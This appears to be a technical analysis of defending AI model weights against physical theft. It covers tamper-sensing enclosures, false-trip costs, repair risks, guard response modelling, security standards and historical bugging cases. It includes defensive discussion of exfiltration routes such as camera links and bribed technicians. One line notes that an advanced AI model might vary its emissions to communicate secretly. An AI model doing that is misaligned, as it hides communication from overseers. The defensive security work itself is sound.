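Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### From a chip to a building

The accelerator's package is the smallest useful boundary, because it holds both the compute chip and the high-bandwidth memory. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with the chip itself would take advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam that can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. Only the chip maker can build protection at this level. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that adding new hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Both periods have to pass before a treaty can rely on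 this protection, but a developer can start using it once it has enough new accelerators to run its best model.

The 2024 flexHEG enclosure surrounds one accelerator, its memory and the secure processor. The secure processor sits between the accelerator and everything else, so it can encrypt whatever leaves. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Disabling the accelerator stops a cheating owner from running it without its rules. For a developer who only wants to protect weights, clearing the memory and erasing the keys is enough.

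The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites its enclosure (under the author name Happel) as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure for accelerators. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents changes to AI chips as small as a nanometre. This is the company's own claim, and no independent test of it is known.

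A tray in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks holds four accelerators together with host processors and their memory. A boundary around the tray would put sensors between an intruder and the host memory, which researchers tapped with cheap interposers in 2025. The links to other trays would still need encryption.

Apple has deployed a boundary of about this size around the servers that handle AI requests from its phones and computers, as described in *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024). During manufacture, staff take high-resolution images of the components, seal the server and activate a tamper switch. After delivery, several teams check the server again while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices won't send data to a server without one.

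Apple aims to protect users' requests, which it spreads over many servers so that someone who compromises one server sees few of them. This does not work for weights, because every group of accelerators that serves a model holds the whole model. Apple also doesn't explain in the announcement what happens when the lid switch trips, and a lid switch alone would not detect a hole cut through the side.

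A rack boundary encloses all the links between the 72 accelerators, so in principle those links could stay unencrypted, although the draft SL5 standard requires encrypting them anyway. Petrie and Aarne think larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, because they depend less on the details of each accelerator and can follow standard rack dimensions. But an attacker has to defeat only one enclosure to reach everything in the rack, which is nine complete copies of a model if each copy takes up eight accelerators.

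*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) proposed hiding a pool of accelerators from the host behind a security controller. The links between the controller and the accelerators carried plaintext, so the design also needed a tamper-detecting mesh around the adapter, server or rack.

The shielded racks in the draft SL5 standard are meant to stop an eavesdropper outside from picking up the hardware's emissions. They must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced AI model might vary those emissions to communicate secretly. The shield has no sensors, so it would not detect drilling. However, the anti-tamper radio also needs a closed metal box, so one rack could provide both shielding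 and tamper detection if the radio works despite the fans, pumps and moving coolant.

At the scale of a building, RAND proposes secure inference data centers divided into strictly separated parts. The design uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical checks of the protocols between the parts. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide presentation by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), lists similar choices. Their data center would have fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site, and would run intermittently for users who can tolerate delays. They see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

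Cankaya and colleagues also put their boundary at the edge of the data center, with taps on every data link that leaves a site of about 100,000 accelerators. Their device records fingerprints of the traffic for later checks. They assume somebody is physically monitoring the building, so the device does not protect against a person who opens a rack.

One prominent proposal, a "tamper-proof secure weight module", does not specify how much hardware the boundary should enclose. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the module eighth in importance and outside the top six for cost-effectiveness, based on scores from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. It describes the module as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse, which could mean anything from a storage card to a sealed rack. If the module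 only stores weights, it is a large HSM and does not protect the copies in use.

| Boundary | Links to encrypt | What crosses it | Who opens it | Accelerators lost in one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | All links out of the accelerator | Power and data through the pins, heat through the lid | Nobody; staff replace it | 1 |
| Board | All links off the board | Power, data cables, heat or thin coolant tubes | The maker or a specialist workshop | 1 |
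| Tray | Links to other trays and the network | Power, data cables, coolant hoses | A repair bench; staff swap whole trays | 4 |
| Rack | Links out of the rack | Heavy power cables, wide coolant pipes, fibre | Technicians, several times a year | 72 |
| Room | Links out of the room | Power and cooling for the whole room, fibre, people | Staff, every day | Thousands |

Little is public about what any of this would cost.

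| Proposal | Cost | Schedule | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG | Under $5,000 for a demonstration unit, most of it for the AI processor | Goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 | Demonstration unit, not meant to meet all the security requirements |
| TamperSec enclosure | None known | None known | No public test known |
| Secure weight module | None in the ranking | None in the ranking | None known |
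| RAND data center | None in RAND's summary | RAND says construction can start with existing technology | RAND recommends starting to build prototypes |
| Shielded racks | None in the draft standard | SL5 by 2028 or 2029 | The draft relies on an existing US government specification |
| Apple's servers | None in the announcement | In service | In service |

### Getting the heat out

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast data links as the main difficulties, because both have to cross the enclosure. It also finds limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. O'Gara and colleagues expect adapting existing enclosures to AI hardware may take substantial work.

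*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the power draw of Nvidia's current 72-accelerator racks at about 120 to 140 kilowatts, which makes liquid cooling mandatory. Water that warms by 10 °C removes one kilowatt for every 1.4 litres a minute, so a 130-kilowatt rack needs about 186 litres a minute. At a flow speed of two metres a second, that requires an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe, each about 44 mm wide. A tray needs hoses about 10 mm wide, and a single 1.2-kilowatt accelerator needs tubes about 4 mm wide. Even these tubes are 14 times as wide as the holes that Immler and colleagues' cover is designed to detect.

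Petrie and Aarne describe several ways around this problem. The enclosure could run between the chip and its cooling plate, so that no coolant enters. It would have to be very thin there and conduct heat much better than the resin discussed earlier. That resin added 2 °C per watt at a thickness of 5 mm, so even a 0.25 mm layer would add 0.1 °C per watt, or 120 °C for a 1.2-kilowatt accelerator.

The coolant could instead pass through a layer that lets liquid in but keeps tools out. Or it could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat through a metal wall to a second loop outside. The closed loop leaves no hole, but it puts a pump inside the enclosure, where it is hard to repair. For air-cooled hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, monitored by radio. They report no tests of these ideas.

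Power cables need filters, because fluctuations in the current can reveal what a processor is doing. The draft SL5 standard requires dedicated power conditioning for the whole protected area. Optical fibre is the easiest cable to bring through a wall, because it conducts no electricity and fits through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves, but the data it carries needs encryption.

### How much do false trips cost?

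Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and each enclosure trips by mistake once every ten years. This rate is an assumption, because no published figure is known for any of these designs.

| Enclosure around | Number of enclosures | False trips a year | Accelerators stopped by each | Accelerator outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| A tray of 4 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
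| A rack of 72 | 1,389 | 139 | 72 | 10,000 |
| A room of 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is the same in every row because enclosure size cancels out. Enclosing whole racks causes far fewer trips than enclosing single accelerators, but each trip stops 72 accelerators.

The enclosure sizes still differ in how many accelerators a trip interrupts. If eight accelerators share a model, a trip in one also stops the other seven until a spare takes over. With single-accelerator enclosures, 10,000 trips would interrupt up to 80,000 accelerators, most of them briefly. A rack trip stops nine complete groups and no accelerators outside the rack. Training is even more sensitive, because losing one accelerator can stop the whole run. A run using the entire site would stop about every 53 minutes with single-accelerator enclosures and every 2.6 days with rack enclosures.

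However, a rack enclosure has more wall, joints and cables than a small one, so it may trip more often. If it tripped five times as often, there would be 50,000 outages a year.

The cost of an outage depends on how long it lasts. The average number of accelerators out of service is

accelerators × trips per enclosure per year × recovery time in years.

| One false trip per enclosure every | Offline on average, 1-hour recovery | 1-day recovery | 1-week recovery | Destroyed each year if the response is permanent |
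|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 274 | 1,918 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 1 | 27 | 192 | 10,000 |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 3 | 19 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the owner replaces each destroyed accelerator at once.

A developer whose enclosures only erase secrets when they detect tampering can tolerate frequent false trips. Even if each enclosure tripped falsely once a year and took a week to recover, less than 2% of the site would be offline on average. False trips must be much rarer if they permanently disable the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. Limiting losses to 2% of the accelerators over a four-year working life would require each enclosure to trip falsely no more than once in 200 years on average.

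After an alarm, reloading the weights takes only minutes, and most of the recovery time goes on finding out whether the alarm was real. If remote checks are enough, the accelerator could be back in service within an hour, but if people have to open and examine the enclosure, it may take a day or more. Two people spending an hour a year on each of 10,000 small enclosures would work 20,000 hours in total, or about ten full-time jobs. If they instead spent an eight-hour day a year on each of 139 racks, they would work about 2,200 hours, or about one full-time job.

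### Repairs open the boundary more often than alarms do

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is roughly 13 or 14 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 accelerators, or about 37 a day at a site with 100,000. The H100 is two generations old, and the newest liquid-cooled racks may be more or less reliable.

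Restarting the machine resolves many of these interruptions. If one in three needs hands-on repair, the site has about 4,500 repairs a year. With rack enclosures, technicians would open each rack about three times a year. Authorized openings would outnumber the 139 false trips by 32 to one, so the repair procedure deserves more attention than the false-trip rate.

Smaller enclosures make repairs safer because a technician can replace a sealed tray without opening it. Faults outside an accelerator enclosure need no special procedure. In the figures from Dubey and colleagues, accelerator problems made up about three-quarters of the hardware interruptions, so technicians could fix the other quarter without touching a sealed accelerator. A failed accelerator may be unable to clear its own memory, though, so the owner should keep it on site until the data has faded or destroy it there.

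Somebody still has to open the failed tray at a repair bench, unless the owner discards it. The tray should erase its keys and weights before anyone opens it. Like an HSM after an erasure, it then can't prove that it is genuine, so returning it to service takes several steps:

1. Two people who did not do the repair compare the inside with reference images and X-rays.
2. They close the enclosure, and its sensors record a new reference.
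3. The accelerators generate new identity keys inside the enclosure.
4. Two approvers sign a certificate for those keys.
5. The HSM releases the data key to the tray, encrypted so that only its accelerators can read it.

An attacker who wants the weights has a good opportunity during the repair, even though the tray holds no weights then. If he adds an implant and the inspectors miss it, the sensors will record the altered tray as normal, the approvers will certify it and the HSM will send it the key. Choosing the replacement tray at random from a stock of inspected trays would help, because he could not tell where or when his altered tray would go into service, but it would not stop an attacker who can get what he wants from any rack.

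The two-person rule is weaker here than it looks, because two bribed technicians can be paired by chance. If 100 technicians work in random pairs, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and over 4,500 repairs a year the two bribed technicians have about a 60% chance of working together at least once. With only 20 technicians, there are 190 possible pairs, and those two would share about 24 repairs a year. A small, carefully vetted team is harder to bribe, but two corrupt members would work together much more often.

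Opening the enclosures less often reduces the risk for any size of team. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the system needs and leaving failed ones in place. They expect this to be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. A rack of 72 could run eight copies of a model on 64 accelerators and keep the other eight, 11% of the total, as spares. At the repair rate assumed above, an average of about three accelerators would fail in a year, and the chance of more than eight failing would be under 1%. Technicians could then open each rack once a year, which would reduce the bribed pair's chance of working together from 60% to about 24%. Spare accelerators don't help when a pump or a switch fails.

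RAND's approach goes further in the same direction. A facility with fixed software, few staff and users who can wait has less reason to open anything in a hurry.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

A saboteur can take accelerators out of service by deliberately triggering their tamper response, which may require only a drill or a hard knock. If the response permanently disables the hardware, an insider who reached 30 racks could destroy 2,160 accelerators, a loss of about $86 million at an assumed $40,000 each. If the response only erases secrets, the owner would lose some working time and have to investigate.

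False trips are a more serious danger when one cause affects many enclosures at once. If a cooling failure makes every rack overheat, temperature sensors could trip all of them within minutes, and radio interference might do the same through radio-based sensors. A crew that can inspect five racks a day would easily keep up with 139 false trips scattered over a year, but would need 278 days to clear all 1,389 racks if they tripped together. The owner therefore has to plan for the largest number of simultaneous trips as well as the average.

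This matters particularly for RAND's proposal because RAND recommends the facilities for national security and emergency response. An adversary would most want to trip the enclosures during a crisis, when users may not tolerate delays they would normally accept.

An attacker can also provoke trips to prepare for a theft. Each trip requires a repair, which a bribed technician may attend. If an enclosure keeps tripping for no visible reason, staff will be tempted to make its sensors less sensitive or switch them off.

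A graded response limits the damage. For a mild anomaly, such as a temperature slightly out of range, the accelerator could clear its weights but keep its identity key, so that it could reload the weights after remote checks, without a site visit. If the mesh were broken, the accelerator would erase the identity key as well. The IBM modules described earlier also react differently to mild and severe conditions. However, an intruder might stay below the severe threshold and wait for the weights to return, so the owner should allow only a few automatic recoveries before someone has to inspect the hardware.

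The designer could also require two different kinds of sensor to agree before anything is erased. Accidental trips would then be very rare, because both sensors would have to give a false alarm at once. But an intruder would only have to disable one of them. That is a poor tradeoff for a developer that can reload its weights in minutes, and a more reasonable one for a flexHEG enclosure that destroys the accelerator.

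### A sealed tray inside a shielded rack

For a developer that can't wait for redesigned chips, the tray looks like the best inner boundary. It encloses the host memory, and technicians already replace trays as units. Its hoses are narrower than a rack's pipes, and it is roughly the size of the server in which Staat and colleagues tested their anti-tamper radio. A tray of four accelerators holds only half of a model that needs eight, so a thief would have to breach two trays to steal the whole model.

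The tray only works as a boundary if the accelerators encrypt their links to other trays. Rubin accelerators do, but Hopper's eight-accelerator mode does not, so a boundary for Hopper has to enclose all eight. In either case, the trays would sit inside a shielded rack in a guarded room, and protection inside the chip package could be added when chip makers offer it.

There is no publicly known test of a sealed, liquid-cooled tray with its accelerators running. A developer could start with a cheap test, fitting sensors to 1,000 trays for a year and recording their alarms without connecting them to any erasure circuit. If each tray had a false alarm once every ten years, the developer would see about 100 that year. If it saw none, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one per tray in about 330 years, at least under the conditions the trays met during the test.

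## What do monitored cages, guards and alarms add?

Tamper sensors protect weights by triggering an erasure. Guards can stop the intruder if they arrive in time, and they can also stop thefts that trip no sensor, such as a technician walking out with a drive. But an attacker can outrun, outnumber or bribe guards.

### A cage in someone else's building

Many companies keep their servers in a building run by another company, which is called colocation. A tenant with valuable equipment often rents a cage, a steel-mesh enclosure around its racks that lets cooling air through. The door has an electronic lock that opens with a keycard, sometimes combined with a PIN or fingerprint. A door contact (a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame) raises an alarm if the door opens without a valid card or stays open too long. Cameras cover the door and the aisles, a computer logs each card use, and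 visitors are escorted.

The landlord usually employs the guards or hires them from a contractor. It also owns the cameras and keeps the logs, so the tenant relies on guards and records that the landlord controls. If the landlord's technicians also repair the tenant's hardware, the landlord is monitoring its own staff when they open the racks.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warned that a spy could rent space beside an American AI company in such a building, or work there as a technician, and then plant a device or swap a component without needing to hack anything.

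Shah and Feldman's argument is stronger for technicians than for other tenants. Servers need constant maintenance, often by short-term local contractors, and a contractor with a card for the cage doesn't have to defeat the lock as another tenant would. Shah and Feldman wrote that either could "easily bypass" keycard doors, cameras and logs, but they cited no case of anyone planting a device in a shared data center. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 over fears of surveillance of a nearby missile base, rather than of another tenant.

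Colocation is estimated to account for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Capacity is the better guide to where large models run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assumes that frontier training takes place in a building with one owner and one tenant. Model copies that serve users seem more likely to run in rented space.

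Chinese and Western firms seem to use some of the same markets and landlords. In The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (2026), an analyst estimated that Chinese firms accounted for 90% of recent leasing deals in Hong Kong and Western firms for the other 10%. The American company Equinix is one of the main operators there. It is therefore reasonable to ask a landlord who rents the next cage, though this evidence doesn't show that a Chinese tenant is next to anyone's model weights.

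### An alarm has to come early enough

Security planners at nuclear sites treat an alarm as useful only if guards can arrive in response before the intruder finishes. Similarly, an HSM must erase its keys before an attacker can extract them.

In a lecture for Sandia National Laboratories, Snell (2014) applied the rule to a saboteur who wants to destroy a pump. The guards need 120 seconds to respond.

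| Where a sensor may detect him | Chance of detection | Time he still needs | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10% | 257 s | Yes |
| Open ground | 10% | 250 s | Yes |
| Outer door | 60% | 205 s | Yes |
| Building interior | 10% | 165 s | Yes |
| Inner wall | 70% | 105 s | No |
| Pump | 100% | 50 s | No |

The chance that at least one of the four early sensors detects him is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9), or 71%. The inner-wall sensor is more likely to detect him than any of those four, but it adds nothing because it trips 15 seconds too late. It would become useful if the wall were strengthened to take another 20 seconds to cut through after the alarm. A more sensitive sensor that tripped at the same moment would not help.

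### Estimating the chance of an interruption

The simple rule treats a guard who arrives one second early as certain to succeed and one who arrives a second late as certain to fail. In practice both times vary. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a Sandia method that allows for this and could run on a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It calculates the probability that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes, which for a single alarm is

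chance of detection × chance of communication × chance that the guards arrive in time.

Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2014) defines communication as the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly and gets through to the response force.

For the last factor, the model assumes that the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time each follow a bell curve. It then calculates

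*z* = (average remaining time − average response time) ÷ √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much each time varies. If *z* is 0, the guards have a 50% chance of arriving in time, and if it is 2, they have about a 98% chance.

Suppose an intruder forces the door of a cage. The door contact has a 90% chance of detecting him, and the alarm has a 97% chance of getting through. On average, he then needs one minute to open an ordinary rack and two minutes to do his work inside, while the guards take five minutes to arrive. The standard deviation of each of these times is 30% of its average, as in Sandia's exercises. The intruder's remaining time is therefore 180 seconds with a standard deviation of 40, and the guards' response time is 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 90. This makes *z* about −1.2, so the guards have an 11% chance of arriving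 in time. The probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.11, or about 10%.

If the rack is hardened and takes ten minutes to open, the remaining time rises to 720 seconds, *z* to about 2.1, and the probability of interruption to 86%. The table also shows the effect of slower guards and of an extra sensor that trips when the intruder starts work on the rack and is as good as the door contact.

| Time to open the rack | Guards' average response | Alarm at the cage door only | Extra alarm at the rack |
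|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10% | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 86% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 83% | 94% |

The extra sensor adds almost nothing on the ordinary rack, because detecting the intruder was not the main problem. *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise about a saboteur in a reactor building, shows the same pattern. The probability of interrupting the saboteur starts at 54%. It rises to 88% when the guards' response time drops from 146 to 90 seconds, and to 99% with two more minutes of delay at the target. Adding a fence sensor after that leaves it at 99%.

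My example's times would need testing, because how long a liquid-cooled AI rack resists power tools is not publicly known.

EASI also evaluates one route at a time, but an intruder will look for a better one, perhaps over the top of the cage. *Adversary path analysis of a physical protection design using a stochastic approach* adds that the standard model doesn't measure the uncertainty in its result.

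Guards who arrive in time must still defeat the intruders, so Snell multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards prevail, counting only guards who match the intruders' capabilities and actually fight. Against seven attackers, ten such guards have a 90% chance of prevailing, but four have a 6% chance. With four guards, the hardened rack's 86% chance of interrupting the intruders becomes about a 5% chance of stopping them.

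An owner can reduce this dependence on guards by also wiring the cage alarm to the accelerators, so that the alarm makes them overwrite their memory. The intruder in the example still needs three minutes after the door contact trips, and the overwrite could take well under a second. However, every false alarm at the cage door would then interrupt service.

### The SL5 facility rules

The draft SL5 standard bases its room requirements on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues call the protected rooms Red Zones. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors must cover every entry point, with motion detection inside.

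Every entrance needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort. One of them must stay with anyone else who enters, including vendors and staff one tier below, and log what that person does.

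The required alarm response time is 5 minutes for open storage, where secrets are kept outside approved containers, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where they are locked in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty. The longer limit makes sense if the container itself slows an intruder down. A running AI rack is not an approved container, so the 5-minute limit seems the right one, although the draft does not state this. A shielded rack wouldn't change this, because its specification covers radio signals, not resistance to tools.

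Even a five-minute response is too slow for the ordinary rack in the example. An owner who meets the response limit still has to check that an intruder would need longer than the limit to finish after the alarm goes off.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. That officer may also have to explain the delay if the room fails certification.

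### What NIST and RAND add

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the draft of NIST's SP 800-239, identifies insiders and physical tampering in shared facilities as threats. But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, so it sets no rules for cages, guards or alarm response. Its remedies are mostly technical, such as more logging, continuous authentication and confidential computing.

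RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, and chose them to counter 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. RAND expects organizations to implement them in stages within 6 to 12 months.

| Document | Intended attacker | Physical protection | Timescale |
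|---|---|---|---|
| Draft SL5 standard | Top-priority state operations | Detailed rules for rooms, entrances and escorts | Years of preparation |
| Draft SP 800-239 | Criminals, insiders and states | Building and personnel out of scope | Groundwork for later guidelines |
| RAND SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Controls adapted from a catalogue that includes physical security | 6 to 12 months |

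A developer could start with SL3 while it plans an SL5 building. Early planning matters because rooms, vestibules and continuous barriers are hard to add to a working data center, whereas the developer can change its badge rules or escort policy in weeks.

### Can a security camera watch a protected room?

Camera footage may be the only way to investigate a broken seal, but the camera may also record PINs, screens or seal numbers. It is a computer with a cable leading out of the room, so an attacker who controls it could use that connection to send out stolen data.

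The draft SL5 standard bars "collaborative computing devices (cameras, microphones, video conferencing)" from Red Zones but never mentions security cameras. The control's title and NIST's explanation concern secure work areas and eavesdropping on conversations, which suggests that the rule is meant for meeting equipment. A fixed security camera is not obviously a collaborative device. However, the draft applies the rule to "all systems and devices" and names cameras without an exception, so a cautious assessor could reject a security camera. The next version should state whether security cameras are allowed.

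Security cameras call for caution because their video connections have enough bandwidth to carry out large amounts of stolen data. A camera that streams video at 8 megabits a second sends out one megabyte a second. If an attacker could replace the video with stolen data, 20 such cameras would send out a terabyte in about 14 hours. A strict cap on the main network link would not prevent this if the camera cables bypassed it.

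The owner could keep the recorder inside the protected room, or point cameras at the entrance from outside. If guards elsewhere need to see the racks, hardware could limit each camera's output to one 100-kilobyte still image every ten seconds. Sending a terabyte out through one camera would then take more than three years, but the guards could still see whether someone was standing at a rack.

### Bribed technicians and bribed guards

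A bribed technician has a work order that explains why the cage and rack are open and why he is spending time there, so the chance of detection falls almost to zero. If a bribed guard is the only person who receives the alarms, he can dismiss them, and the chance of communication falls to zero. EASI multiplies these factors, so a hardened rack does not help in either case.

| Measure | With a bribed technician | With a bribed technician and guard |
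|---|---|---|
| Locks, door contacts and hardened racks | Fail, because he has permission to open them | Fail |
| Guard watching live video | Works only if the guard understands the repair | Fails |
| Escort or second technician | Works if that person is honest and competent | Works if the guard is not the escort |
| Search at the exit | May find a drive | Fails if the guard does the search |
| Recordings that another company keeps | Provide evidence later | Provide evidence later |
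| Keys that only people elsewhere can release | Work against stolen disks | Work against stolen disks |
| Erasure before a tray opens | Works if he cannot disable it | Works if neither can disable it |

An escort can protect the rack during a repair only if they know what the repair should look like. A guard may notice someone pocketing a part but is unlikely to be able to tell a genuine network card from an altered one. The SL5 draft requires the escort to come from the top vetting tier, which addresses trust more directly than technical skill.

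Exit searches are also harder than the weights' file size suggests, because a drive that holds several terabytes can be as small as a stick of chewing gum. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" because the files run to terabytes, but that size helps mainly against theft over a slow network link. A technician who replaces drives has a reason to carry one, so the exit check has to match each drive's serial number to the work order. Encryption helps more, provided the technician cannot get the key.

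Vetting reduces the number of people an attacker can recruit, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have limited means to vet staff. They want staff in the top tier rescreened every 13 months. They also question how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

A large staff makes collusion more likely. Suppose one person in 50 would accept a bribe, and a site has 50 technicians and 20 guards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one technician and at least one guard would accept is about 21%. An attacker who has bribed both can wait for a shift they share. The risk is probably higher if both groups work for the same contractor, since a recruiter inside that company could approach them all.

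The owner can make this harder by dividing security work among several employers. The landlord's guards could respond to alarms, the owner's staff could escort technicians, and a monitoring room run by a third company could receive a copy of every alarm and recording. A guard who dismissed an alarm would then have to explain the decision to a stranger at another company.

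## What does detection buy against a state's close-access operation?

A state that gets its people or parts next to the hardware may steal the weights even if it breaks a seal or a camera records the intrusion. Whether detection helps the owner depends mostly on when it happens.

### Bugs, intercepted parcels and a parked car

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence read much of what Americans typed on 16 electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, describes the operation using files from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which called its investigation GUNMAN. Each typewriter had a bug hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. The bug sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text in short radio bursts. The Soviets probably installed the bugs while their customs officials held the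 typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one.

American inspectors came close to finding the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but couldn't work out what it was for. That year a technician X-rayed typewriters, but only around the motor and power switch, because he assumed a bug would draw its power there, while the bugs then in place ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch them off by remote control during an inspection.

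In 1983 NSA learned that an ally had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy. NSA replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old equipment, which weighed 11 tons, back to the US, where about 25 people searched it. In July 1984 one of them noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine, and found a different bug. He later said he had been lucky to find it.

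If the embassy's inspections had had the 5% weekly chance of discovery used in the earlier seal example, the first bug would have had about a one in a billion chance of lasting as long as it did. The inspectors were looking in the wrong places, so more frequent inspections of the same kind would not have helped.

American agencies planted devices too. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article, describes how staff diverted servers and routers in shipment, opened the packages, added implants and sent the equipment on. One device went to Syria's telecommunications company. Its implant first contacted NSA after several months and gave the agency access to a mobile phone network it had never penetrated, allowing it to collect records of who called whom and where they were. The article mentions no sign that the Syrians noticed.

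The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which draws on leaked US intelligence documents, describes a French operation of the same kind. French intelligence began supplying computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything on them.

Dutch counter-intelligence stopped a Russian operation much earlier. In April 2018 it caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague, beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their rental car held an antenna and equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The officers had been in the country for three days. With help from British intelligence, the Dutch found them by watching people, not through any seal or sensor at the OPCW.

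### Two seizures in the open

North Korea captured the American spy ship USS Pueblo in January 1968. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment, according to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*. They used hammers and a fire axe, knocking components off circuit boards and leaving the pieces on the deck. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) reports NSA's conclusion that perhaps 80% of the documents and 95% of the cryptologic equipment survived.

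In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan about 40 minutes later, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The crew started destroying material only after the pilot decided to land, which left them about 20 minutes. They had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand. The fire axe was too blunt to wreck equipment, so they stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair. Only one of the 24 people aboard had ever taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight. China got all the data and software on the plane's two most sensitive computers.

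The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) reproduces the leaked investigation by the Navy and NSA. The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the plane, and they mainly blamed a lack of training. CBS News reported that another Navy inquiry found no fault with the crew but recommended regular destruction drills.

| Operation | Access | Duration | How the victim found out | Loss |
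|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUNMAN | Typewriters in Soviet customs | About 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays | Never quantified |
| NSA in Syria | Network equipment in shipment | Months before first contact; end not reported | No discovery reported | Call records and access to calls |
| OPCW | Car beside the building | 3 days | Surveillance of the officers | None reported |
| USS Pueblo | Capture at sea | 30–45 minutes for destruction | Immediately | Most documents and cipher equipment |
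| EP-3 | Emergency landing | About 20 minutes for destruction | Immediately | Surveillance software and data, some keys |

This table includes covert operations only if they were discovered or leaked, so others may have lasted longer. In a secret 2009 report quoted by The Intercept, US intelligence agencies conceded that they lacked the access and technology to detect such supply-chain operations reliably.

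### Keys can be replaced, but weights cannot

After both seizures, the United States limited the damage by changing its keys. NSA expected enemies to capture cipher equipment occasionally and relied on daily key changes to keep messages secure. The day after the Pueblo's capture, it told everyone who held the same main keys to stop using them. After the EP-3 landed, the military replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. Replacing the last one, a GPS key with 250,000 users, took nearly two weeks.

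The EP-3 investigators rated the damage to American encryption as low but the damage to tactical surveillance as medium, because the surveillance software and manuals contained nothing like a key that someone could change. They recommended encrypting such material so that it would be useless to a captor.

Stolen model weights, like the surveillance software, keep working even if the developer trains a new model. Detection without prevention is therefore worthless once a complete copy has left, but it can still be useful against an intruder who has not finished copying or who will come back for the next model.

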